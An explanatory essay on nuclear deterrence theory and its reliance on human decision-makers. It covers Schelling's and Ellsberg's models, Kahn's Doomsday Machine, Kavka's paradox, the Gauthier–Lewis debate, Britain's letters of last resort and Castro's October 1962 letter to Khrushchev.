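# Nuclear deterrence and its dependence on human decision-makers

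## How nuclear deterrence works and what it assumes about decision-makers

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Deterrence can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades an enemy that its attack would fail. Deterrence by punishment persuades the enemy that even a successful attack would bring retaliation against its cities, industry or armed forces, and that the damage would outweigh any gain. The nine nuclear-armed states rely mostly on punishment, since none of them can reliably stop a large missile attack after launch.

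Nuclear weapons came before deterrence theory. Early American plans were for a massive attack on the Soviet Union and its allies, and The India Forum (2025) reports that Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear-war planner, gave 600 million dead as one rough estimate. In 1949 the Soviet Union showed that it had the bomb, and as its forces grew, the American threat became harder to believe because a government would have little reason to start a war that would destroy its own country. Strategists call this the problem of credibility. A threat is credible to the degree that the other side believes the threatener will carry it out.

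A country with nuclear weapons can deter a first strike only if it can retaliate with the weapons that survive. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, the American research organisation where much of the theory took shape, argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), distinguishing this ability to strike second from the ability to strike first. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that, even with the bombers in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of any one of them surviving an attack by such an enemy was about one in a million.

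Mutual assured destruction exists when each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, an outline from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, dates its start to 1968, after an American monopoly, a "delicate balance" in the 1950s and some years of American superiority. Neither the American nor the Soviet government ever fully accepted it as a goal. Its attraction is strategic stability, which means that no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first, even in a crisis.

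### The attacker's calculation

Suppose a government is considering an attack. Let G be what it expects to gain, L the loss that retaliation would inflict, as that government values the loss, and q the chance, in its own estimate, that retaliation will come. The attack is then worth G − q × L to it, and it holds back if

q × L > G

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody can measure these quantities for a real government. If G = 10 and L = 1,000, the break-even point is a 1% chance of retaliation, and any higher chance deters. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when they are not very believable, because the loss is so large that a small chance of it is enough.

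Now let L be 5 and keep G at 10. If retaliation is certain (q = 1), the attacker loses 5 but still comes out 5 ahead, so it attacks. Since q cannot exceed 1, making retaliation more reliable cannot deter an attack when L is smaller than G.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped formalize deterrence theory, derived the same rule in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his version, the attacker gains 1 if unpunished and ends at −X if punished, so the threat works when the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). This is the condition above with G = 1 and L = 1 + X, where L is the difference between the unpunished and punished outcomes.

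L depends on how the decision-maker values the losses, not only on the number of casualties. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he thought that in some plausible circumstances Soviet leaders could expect to lose far fewer in a well-planned nuclear war. Decision-makers may also value something other than their country. A leader with a deep bunker, for example, might consider losing power worse than losing several cities.

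Schelling also pointed out that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies. Someone who expects to be destroyed either way has no reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore needs some common interest between the opponents, if only in both staying alive, and it cannot work where their interests are completely opposed.

### When waiting looks more dangerous than attacking

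The simple condition treats peace as the alternative to attack. In a crisis the alternative may be to wait and be struck. Let r be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack, and W the loss that such an attack would cause. Waiting now has an expected cost of r × W, and striking first looks better when

r × W > q × L − G

Ellsberg made this comparison between "Wait" and "Strike" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and solved for the probability of an enemy attack at which the two choices are equally good. He called this probability the critical risk. In the notation used here, it is (q × L − G)/W.

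If W and L are both 1,000, q is 0.9 and G is 10, the threshold for r is 0.89, so the government has to be almost sure that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense. If a first strike would destroy enough enemy weapons to cut L to 300, the threshold falls to 0.26. A government that wants above all to survive would then strike first on a suspicion it thinks is probably wrong.

How much the government wants to survive hardly matters here. Halving the value it puts on survival, so that L is 150 and W is 500, moves the threshold only from 0.26 to 0.25. A strong wish to survive restrains an attacker who is after a gain. It gives much less protection against an attacker who is afraid, because the same wish makes that attacker dread both the retaliation and the attack it expects, and its choice depends on which would do more damage.

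Adding weapons can make this worse. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. Soviet forces could destroy them in a first strike, so the missiles would add little to American retaliation but a good deal to an American first strike. If they raised W from 1,000 to 1,500 in the figures above and left q × L at 900, the Soviet threshold would drop from 0.89 to 0.59. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect because they survive a first strike and so keep retaliation heavy.

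Each side's r also depends on what it thinks the other fears. Schelling compared the situation to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. In Schelling's first model, these fears do not reinforce each other and gradually raise the danger. He gave each player a known probability of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and set the payoffs at 1 for peace, 0 for a joint attack, 0.5 for a lone attacker and −0.5 for the victim. With a probability of 0.2 on each side, both players still do best to hold back. At 0.8, both attack. The change happens abruptly at 0.5, so a crisis could look safe until shortly before it became dangerous.

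### Making pointless retaliation believable

Deterrence requires an attacker to care about a loss and to believe that the loss will come. That belief depends on how the attacker expects the defender to act. Once a first strike has landed, retaliation restores nothing and may bring on further attacks, so the attacker must believe that the defender would retaliate anyway. The defender doesn't need a wish to survive for this threat to work, and a leader who wants to keep the cities that remain has a reason not to fire.

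The game of chicken is a simple model of the problem. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point and the one who holds course gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 100. A driver should then swerve if the chance that the other will hold course is greater than 1%. Each driver therefore wants to convince the other that there is more than a 1% chance he will hold course, and each knows that the other would rather swerve than die.

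Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up later choices so that others believe a threat or promise. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly disables his steering makes his threat by, in Schelling's words, "losing the power to do otherwise". This works only if the other driver sees it, can still swerve, and prefers swerving to a crash. If both drivers disable their steering at the same moment, they crash and die.

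Contrary to common belief, having more options, information or self-control can be a handicap, and Schelling collected examples. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which left the people they threatened less able to give in. The secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which removes an intimidator's power over them. American troops in Europe served partly as a "trip wire", so that a Soviet attack would draw the United States into war whether or not Washington still wanted to fight. A government can also put the weapons in the hands of whoever is most resolved to use them. The same logic extends to machines. Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that would leave no choice at all, and the Soviet Union built a real system, Perimeter, to preserve its ability to retaliate after the death of its leadership.

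Committing to certain retaliation is risky, however, if the threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its strength. The threatener may have misjudged what the enemy wants, the warning may never have arrived, or the enemy may already be committed. Schelling assigned a probability to such failures. Suppose it is 5%, and the threatener gains 1 if deterrence succeeds but loses 1,000 if he carries out the threat. A threat to act for certain then has an expected value of 0.95 − 50, or about −49, which is worse than making no threat. A threat to act with a probability of 1% is worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, and it still deters an enemy who would lose as much from the punishment as the threatener. This argument is strongest against threats of all-out retaliation for lesser provocations. After a full nuclear attack, the retaliator has little left to lose by acting.

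It is hard to make a credible threat to retaliate with a probability of 1%. A government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it will have a choice, and the enemy can guess what it will prefer when the time comes. Schelling's solution, first set out in a 1959 RAND paper, was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. For example, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is not believable from someone who would also drown, but rocking the boat is a believable threat because it might tip by itself.

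Schelling's ideal device for coercing an enemy was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and, on certain numbers, starts a total war. The owner shows the enemy that the box will run until the enemy meets the owner's demands, and that the owner cannot stop it. The daily risk can be low because risk accumulates. A 1% chance each week comes to about 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year. In a footnote, Schelling added that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, because an enemy facing an automatic device has less reason to wait and test the owner's nerve. This argument depends on the enemy understanding the device and being able to comply in time.

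Real crises have no such box, and Schelling thought they did not need one. Officials disagree, messages go astray, subordinates act on delegated authority, and warning systems give false alarms. No government knows exactly what it will do, so a limited war or a confrontation over a city carries some risk of general war that neither side intends. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of that risk. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper and more slippery on the way down, with the two opponents roped together. On this account, part of the threat comes from the fallibility of human decision-makers, and deterrence depends on a danger that can kill everyone it is meant to protect. Schelling compared coming through a crisis safely to surviving one round of Russian roulette, since a good outcome is little evidence of how large the danger was.

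### Rationality and the wish to survive

Writers on deterrence often say that it requires rational opponents, but rationality does not include the wish to survive. Schelling called it "a collection of attributes", and a decision-maker can fall short of it by holding inconsistent values, calculating badly, or being unable to receive messages. A committee can also fall short because its members want different things. All of these concern how well someone pursues a goal, not what the goal is. A leader who puts L at 5 because he expects a reward after death, or because the cause matters more to him than the country, can reason without error and still attack.

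Someone who very much wants to live may still be impossible to deter if he has not heard the threat or misjudges the odds. People can also gain an advantage by seeming indifferent to harm. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes deliberately adopt a careless attitude to their own injury, which makes threats against them useless and makes their own threats more effective.

Much of the recent criticism of deterrence theory concerns how people calculate. *Human Rationality and Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2020 essay by John Borrie for the British think tank Chatham House, lists three weaknesses that psychologists have found: people's preferences are often unstable, biases affect how they take in evidence, and they judge probability poorly, so they tend to treat unlikely events as impossible. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the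 other can accept or reject the offer, people regularly reject low offers even though both players then get nothing. Borrie also reports that people take more risks when they stand to gain than when they stand to lose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work he draws on, found roughly the reverse. Their finding is more worrying for deterrence, because a leader in a nuclear crisis is usually choosing between losses.

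Not all of these results suggest a greater risk of war. A willingness to punish unfairness at one's own expense distorts an attacker's weighing of costs and gains, but it makes a retaliator's threat more believable. The experiments also involved only small sums in a laboratory, and there have been too few nuclear crises to show how far their results apply to a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Schelling defended the assumption of rationality as productive for building theory, without claiming that governments are coolly rational. He left its fit with actual behaviour to be judged later.

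### The steps a machine could take over

Nuclear command and control is the name for the people, sensors, rules and communications through which a state orders its nuclear weapons to launch or holds them back. Between an enemy launch and a retaliatory one there are six steps, and a machine could in principle perform any of them:

1. **Detecting.** Satellites and radars register signs of an attack.
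2. **Assessing.** Someone or something judges whether the signs are real, how large the attack is and where it comes from.
3. **Recommending.** Advisers or software set out the possible responses and favour one.
4. **Deciding.** A person with authority orders a launch or declines to.
5. **Transmitting.** The order travels to the forces, which check that it is genuine.
6. **Launching.** Crews or equipment fire the weapons.

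Machines have done much of the detecting for decades. A rule that keeps a human in the loop reserves the fourth step for a person. An automated launch system, once somebody has switched it on, can launch nuclear weapons with no further human decision. Between these lie arrangements in which a person formally decides but depends on the machines' output from the first three steps. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it, can make that decision a formality. Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin write in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that AI systems that interpret warning data or advise on a response may have to be trained on simulations and wargames, because there have been so few nuclear crises, and that these systems may be unable to explain their outputs.

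Errors can enter at any step. Trinkunas and Lin describe an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. The sensors had worked, but a fault in how the alarm was passed on caused Volk airfield in Wisconsin to sound the alarm that meant war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

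At the fourth and fifth steps, an attacker can hope to prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons themselves. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, from affordable and safe operation in peacetime to the destruction of the target. The third was deciding to retaliate and communicating that decision. Submarines survive attacks well but do badly at this hurdle, since an enemy can jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres. An attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications that could order retaliation is called decapitation. States can guard against it without an automated launch system by giving subordinates authority in advance to launch under stated conditions (pre-delegation), or by launching on warning, after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. Launch on warning leaves little time for assessment,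 and Wohlstetter noted that a missile, once fired, offered no dependable means of recall, whereas bombers could take off on ambiguous evidence and return to base unless they received an order to go on.

Suppose that, leaving aside the peacetime hurdle, the retaliatory force has a 50% chance of clearing the third hurdle, because the leaders may be dead or may hesitate, and a 90% chance of clearing each of the others. Then q is about 0.33. A machine at the fourth and fifth steps that never failed at the third hurdle would double q to about 0.66. With G = 10 and L = 1,000, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker seeking gain, so the machine would not change his decision. It matters more to a government that fears being attacked. With W = 1,000, the machine raises the threshold for r from 0.32 to 0.65, so a government that thinks it has an even chance of being attacked now does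 better to wait than to strike first.

The benefit disappears if the enemy also thinks the machine might launch by mistake, because that fear raises r. Launching faster may increase the physical damage from retaliation, since fewer missiles are lost on the ground, but it doesn't change L, the value the attacker places on what the missiles destroy. If L is 5, the improvement from 0.33 to 0.66 is worth less than 2, compared with a gain of 10.

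## Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* and an article the same year, Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, described a machine that took Schelling's idea of commitment to its extreme. If an enemy crossed a stated line, a computer would destroy all human life, and nobody could stop it. Kahn, who did not want anyone to build the machine, used it to argue that the usual tests of a good deterrent were incomplete, since a device could pass almost all of them and still be something no sensible government would buy.

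In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, Kahn (1960) imagined a $10 billion device that could destroy the earth. Its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, and connect it to a computer that monitors thousands of sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack. If the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a strike, he would die along with the Soviet population. Kahn stressed Khrushchev's own death because most deterrents kill populations rather than decision-makers.

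In the notation of the previous section, the machine raises q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, close to 1. It may also raise L, the loss as the attacker values it, if he cares more about his own life than about his citizens' lives. The increase in L comes from the size of the explosion, so an ordinary arsenal under automatic control would not produce it.

### Six qualities of a deterrent

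Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on all of these except controllability.

Nothing could be more frightening than the Doomsday Machine. It is inexorable, in part because an enemy could hardly destroy it in time. The electromagnetic waves that would trigger it travel faster than the shock wave that might wreck it. Unlike ordinary retaliation, it does not need many complicated parts to work together almost perfectly in the chaos after an attack. It also has no human operator who might lose his resolve out of pity or under enemy threats. It is persuasive because even a simple-minded person could understand what it would do, and it would probably cost little compared with existing weapons budgets.

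Kahn thought a Doomsday Machine was less likely to be triggered by accident or without authorisation than Polaris submarine missiles, Minuteman land-based missiles or bombers kept in the air on alert, because it would have very few buttons and its designers could see where trouble might start. He still considered the risk too high, given what one accident would do.

The machine cannot be adequately controlled. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) reprints the book's objection that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Nobody has a chance to intervene or make a final decision. Giving people control of the trigger would not have satisfied Kahn either, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He doubted that the United States, NATO or even the Soviet Union would spend billions of dollars to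 give them that power. He expected that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an adversary to the point of surrender.

This raised the awkward question of how many lives a government would stake on deterrence with real weapons, if it would not stake the world's three billion. Kahn thought the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths in an all-out war, partly because they considered such a war a remote possibility. They might still refuse a weapon that made deterrence more reliable but multiplied the possible deaths by ten. Kahn concluded that some of the weapons then under discussion might also be unacceptable, or that people were talking about them in the wrong way, and very likely both.

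Kahn had once been wary of mentioning the machine, in case an overenthusiastic colonel issued a requirement for one. But in two years of briefings, officers and senior civilians everywhere rejected it. The exceptions were mostly scientists and engineers who, in Kahn's view, focused only on the effectiveness of deterrence.

Kahn expected the United States and the Soviet Union to refrain from building the machine partly because both benefited from the existing order, but he was less confident about other countries and later decades. A state like the Germany of 1933, rich enough to build the machine and ambitious or desperate enough to gamble everything, might decide differently. It could use the machine as a shield while it attacked its neighbours and destroyed two or three cities of any country that interfered, though it would be unlikely to threaten the world with annihilation to get its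 way. Because the machine would deter any attack on such a state, it would make the state more likely to attack others.

### The Hurry Machine and the Homicide Pact

The basic machine deters only a nuclear attack on its owner's territory. Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was also meant to deter lesser offences. Its computer would be "well informed" about world affairs. The United States would publish a Soviet Criminal Code listing in great detail every act the Soviet Union must not commit, and any violation would end the world.

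Kahn saw two faults in this plan. First, the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. Second, even if one side published first and the other gave way, no list of forbidden acts could be both useful and unambiguous, and the first disagreement about what a rule meant would destroy the world. A more reliable computer would not solve this problem, because the ambiguity is in the rules themselves.

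The Homicide Pact Machine, which Kahn called the Suicide Pact Machine in his article, threatens less destruction than the Doomsday Machine. Each side is prepared to destroy the other automatically, and neither builds defences for its own society. Neutral countries have much more reason to prefer this arrangement. Kahn added, with some irony, that it also spares a nation the bizarre fate of being killed by its own equipment, since policy-makers seemed to prefer being killed by the enemy.

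Kahn took this device more seriously than the other two because it resembled real policy. NATO had half-intentionally relied on something like it, and he thought the United States had come extremely close to adopting it officially. Mutual assured destruction, as later strategists described it, also involves exposed populations and certain ruin, but a person still has to order the retaliation.

### Why a survivor might not retaliate

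Kahn's machine solves the problem that a country's best plan before an attack differs from its best action afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would do a country 100 units of harm and that retaliating would add another 10, through fallout and further strikes. Suppose also that a sincere intention to retaliate, which the enemy recognises, cuts the chance of attack from 10% to 1%. Without the intention, the expected harm is 10% of 100, or 10. With it, the expected harm is 1% of 110, or 1.1, so the country should form the intention.

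If the enemy attacks anyway, the country loses 100 and cannot recover it. Retaliation would raise the loss to 110, so out of self-interest the country should not retaliate. The enemy can do this calculation too. If he expects the survivors to act on it, the threat does not deter him and the chance of attack stays at 10%.

Kahn thought a real president might reason this way. He wrote in the book that a president whose anger abated for long enough would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation (reproduced in *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's 2010 collection of extracts). Kahn called the general strategy the "rationality of irrationality" because it can be rational to commit to an act that would be irrational to carry out.

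The owner of a doomsday machine makes the only decision about retaliation before any attack, when he switches the machine on, and at that point the calculation favours retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the advantage of a computer as that it does not take into account whether a launch would be irrational or enormously harmful unless someone programs it to.

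People might retaliate without a machine, out of anger, loyalty, or obedience to orders, so the problem is less severe in practice than in the calculation above. But an enemy has to guess at those motives in advance, and a government that relies on them needs its officers to act against their country's interests, as that calculation defines them.

### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) gave the problem a moral form in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But it knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the whole world's recovery and perhaps release enough fallout to end the human race.

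Kavka called this a Special Deterrent Situation and defined it by four conditions:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely prevent it.
- The harm threatened is very large, and roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

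Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka called this the Wrongful Intentions Principle and found it, at least implicitly, in writers from Abelard to Kant and Sidgwick. It also seems to apply to conditional intentions. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes.

Kavka argued against the principle from the assumption that when a disaster is large enough and involves serious injustice, a person should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that this carries at most a small risk of committing an inherently evil act. Forming the intention meets that test in a Special Deterrent Situation, so it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. Kavka explained that an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention itself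 affects the enemy's behaviour. If it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. The defender may also have no wish to retaliate, unlike the man with the polite neighbour, who wants to kill.

A good and rational person who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating also cannot sincerely intend to do it, however firmly he promises himself that he will. Only someone less good or less rational can, such as a vengeful person who wants to punish the attacker at any cost to others. Kavka concluded that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself, for instance through re-education that changed his values. A government that already had the corrupt intention might have a duty not to reform.

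One objection is that bluffing would be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka answered that a defender could do both, and keep bluffing if the attempt at self-corruption failed. He accepted that bluffing is usually a promising choice, and that few real cases will therefore meet all four conditions. How far his argument applies to nuclear policy depends on whether strategists are right that only a real intention deters.

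He also noted that a defender can delegate the punishment to someone or something else. Writers on conflict had considered people known to be highly motivated to punish the offence, and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Kavka added a third option, the defender's own corrupted future self. Only the machine lets everyone involved keep their ordinary values. But the arrangement is still not innocent, because whoever switches the machine on accepts a chance of killing millions of people, even though nobody will have to choose whether to retaliate when the time comes.

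### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

David Gauthier, a philosopher who worked on rational choice, took the opposite view of the act itself in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, which largely left morality aside. He argued that if forming the intention to retaliate gives a country the best expected result, even counting the chance that deterrence fails, then it is rational both to form the intention and to carry it out. On this view, the country in the example above chooses well when it accepts an expected loss of 1.1 instead of 10. If it is attacked anyway, it should retaliate, because retaliation is part of the plan that was best when the country adopted it.

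MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Gauthier's view challenged the central dogma of the theory of instrumental rationality, that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility. The view is attractive because someone who judges every action separately cannot make certain useful threats, and so ends up worse off by his own standard. On this view, a perfectly rational government could credibly threaten to retaliate without a doomsday machine.

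David Lewis, another philosopher, agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected its main step. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he argued that intending to retaliate and retaliating are separate actions that need separate judgements: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency in approving of one action and condemning the other.

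Lewis then raised a better argument on Gauthier's behalf. An intention needs a desire behind it, so a person who implants in himself the intention to retaliate must also implant a desire to do so. Retaliating then looks rational because it satisfies that desire. Lewis replied that it is rational only in a minimal sense, since it satisfies the one implanted desire but works against the rest of what the person wants.

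Lewis also asked what to think of the officers in the missile fields and submarines. If the paradox described them, they would be great patriots for forming the intention to retaliate and "fiends in human shape" for having it. He was willing to call them both. He would not reproach them for vengefulness itself, which he considered inseparable from loving one's country, but most of their vengeance would fall on people who had no say in the attack and were themselves the attacker's victims.

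Other philosophers drew the simpler conclusion that the intention itself is wrong. Anthony Kenny had argued this in 1965, and Kavka replied that Kenny was applying the Wrongful Intentions Principle to the kind of case where it is most doubtful. Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States practised. A country could avoid it by pretending to have the intention, making retaliation automatic, or leaving the enemy uncertain.

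Gauthier later withdrew part of his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if, when the time comes, doing so still leaves a person better off than if he had never adopted the plan. A farmer who promised to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own passes this test, because he has already had the neighbour's help. A country whose deterrent threat has failed does not, because it has suffered the attack and retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had made no threat. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, the 1984 theory supposedly counted both assurances and threats as rational to fulfil, while the 1994 theory counted only assurances.

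This correction was right, because the benefit of a deterrent threat comes entirely before the attack and no later action can recover it. But the correction also restores the problem Gauthier had tried to remove. If a rational survivor would hold fire, an enemy who expects rational survivors has less to fear, and a defender must rely on anger, bluff, uncertainty or a machine.

### Britain's letters of last resort

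In Britain, the prime minister makes this decision in advance. On entering office, each prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of Britain's four nuclear-missile submarines, instructing them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister. A commander may open the letter only in that case, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options are thought to include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The public does not know what any prime minister chose.

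Writing the letter in advance removes the panic and anger of the moment, but the prime minister still knows that it will matter only if deterrence has already failed, so the choice is between losing 100 and losing 110. As long as the letter stays secret, an order to retaliate adds nothing to deterrence, because the enemy responds to what he expects the letter to contain.

A prime minister can therefore publicly threaten retaliation while secretly forbidding it. A handwritten letter that one person composes and nobody else reads is about as safe from leaks as a state secret can be, whereas Kavka had assumed that a nation's bluff would leak because nations decide collectively. The enemy has to allow for some chance that the letter orders a launch, and even a small chance can be enough to deter him.

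Public statements can change that estimate. In 2016 Theresa May, then prime minister, told Parliament she would be prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 people. The year before, Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, had said he would never use nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, an enemy could have made a fair guess at what his letters said.

Kahn's machine leaves much less room for a private change of mind, because engineers have to write and test its program and the enemy needs some evidence of what it would do. The British system also relies on a submarine's human crew to carry out the order. This makes retaliation less certain than with Kahn's computer, but it makes a single fault less likely to start an accidental war.

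### Weighing attacks against accidents

A government that considers automatic retaliation has to compare the attacks it would prevent with the accidents it might cause. Let a be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack when people control retaliation, and h the yearly chance that those people launch by mistake. With a machine, the chance of attack changes to a′ and the chance of a mistaken launch to f. If each event would be equally bad, and the chances are small enough to add together, the machine helps only if

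a + h > a′ + f

Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, a, is 0.5% and the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by humans, h, is 0.1%. The total yearly risk under human control is then 0.6%. The machine cuts the chance of attack by four-fifths, to 0.1%, but has a 1% chance of launching by mistake each year, which raises the total to 1.1%. Over 50 years, the risk of at least one catastrophe rises from about 26% to 42%.

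With the other figures unchanged, a mistaken-launch rate of 0.5% a year would make the yearly risk the same with or without the machine. At 0.3%, the yearly risk would fall to 0.4% and the 50-year risk to about 18%. The machine can only remove the risk of attack that existed without it, so a country that already deters its enemies well has little to gain and needs an extremely reliable machine to gain anything.

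All of these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Kahn wrote that nobody could realistically estimate the chance of accidental war. He strongly doubted that it was above 1 in 10 a year, but he considered even 1 in 100 unsatisfactory. At 1 in 100 a year, the risk over 50 years is nearly 40%. He also asked people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the vulnerable force.

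The example assumes that the machine is more prone to error than people. Kahn believed his own device would be less prone to error, at least compared with the complicated missile and bomber forces of his time, but he still rejected it. His objection becomes clear when the comparison accounts for how many people each kind of failure would kill. If a failure of the machine kills ten times as many people, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by ten. Under human control, the yearly figure is 0.6%. With the machine, the remaining 0.1% chance of attack alone counts as 1%, so the machine increases expected deaths even if it never launches by mistake.

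A Doomsday Machine may also fail to reduce the chance of attack. Kahn noted that many people would regard building one as the greatest provocation short of an attack. An enemy who learned of the project might strike before it was finished, which would raise the risk of attack during the years of construction.

### Secret machines and attackers who accept death

A Doomsday Machine can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it. Stanley Kubrick built the plot of his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* on this point and borrowed the device's name from Kahn. In a passage published by the broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg recounts that the Soviet leader in the film has installed a Doomsday Machine but not yet revealed it to the world. A rogue American commander sends bombers without presidential authority, and a single explosion sets the machine off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser,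 protests that such a machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret.

In the notation above, keeping the machine secret leaves a′ equal to a, so the owner accepts f, the machine's risk of error, without preventing any attacks. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its real system, Perimeter, secret during the Cold War.

Announcing a doomsday machine may not be enough to deter an enemy, since any government can claim to have one. The enemy has to believe that the machine exists, that it works and that its owner cannot switch it off under pressure. Evidence of this might also help the enemy disable it. A fake machine that the enemy believed in would deter just as well as a real one, with no risk of a mistaken launch, but only until someone exposed it.

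Even a doomsday machine that everyone believes in cannot deter an attacker who does not mind dying, unless he cares about someone else it would kill. Raising q does not deter him as long as L is smaller than G.

An attacker who wants the world to end would need only five bombs to set off Kahn's machine. Against an ordinary arsenal, he would need enormous forces of his own or would have to hope that a limited attack led to a general war.

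## Castro's letter of October 1962 and leaders who accept destruction

Fidel Castro is probably the closest real example of a leader willing to accept destruction. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he advised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Castro did not expect Cuba to survive the war that would follow.

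The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba that summer. On 22 October President Kennedy revealed the missiles and announced a naval blockade. Castro expected an attack and spent the night of 26–27 October in a bunker beneath the Soviet embassy in Havana, drafting a letter to Khrushchev that the ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, helped translate into Russian.

### What the letter proposed

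The Kennedy presidential library's English text, *Fidel Castro's Letter*, opens with a prediction that the United States would attack within 24 to 72 hours. Castro thought an air strike on particular targets most likely and a full invasion less likely but possible. His advice applied only if the Americans invaded. The Soviet Union must then never allow them a chance to strike it first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever". He wrote that there would be no other solution, however harsh and terrible this one was.

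Castro never explicitly asked for a Soviet nuclear strike in the letter, but Alekseev asked him that night whether he was requesting one. According to the conversation quoted in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018), Castro answered that under certain circumstances they should forestall the Americans without waiting for the first nuclear blow.

Khrushchev replied on 30 October, two days after he had agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. In the translation in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), a collection of the Castro and Khrushchev letters, he said that Castro had proposed a first strike, which would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win later. He was less polite in his private *Notes of N.S.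 Khrushchev* (1962), made before he dictated the reply. There he compared Castro to a peasant in a poem who is saved from a bear by a hired hand with an axe, then scolds the man for spoiling the bearskin. Khrushchev thought Castro had suggested nuclear war out of desperation.

Castro protested that Khrushchev had misunderstood him or that the translation was wrong. He said he had meant a strike only if the United States attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. In *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Alekseev reported replying that the translation was correct, that Moscow had probably understood the condition, and that even after an attack one could hardly turn to nuclear weapons mechanically without looking for other means. Thirty years later, Alekseev said that he and his colleague had not fully mastered Spanish and that a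 better translation might have worried Khrushchev less.

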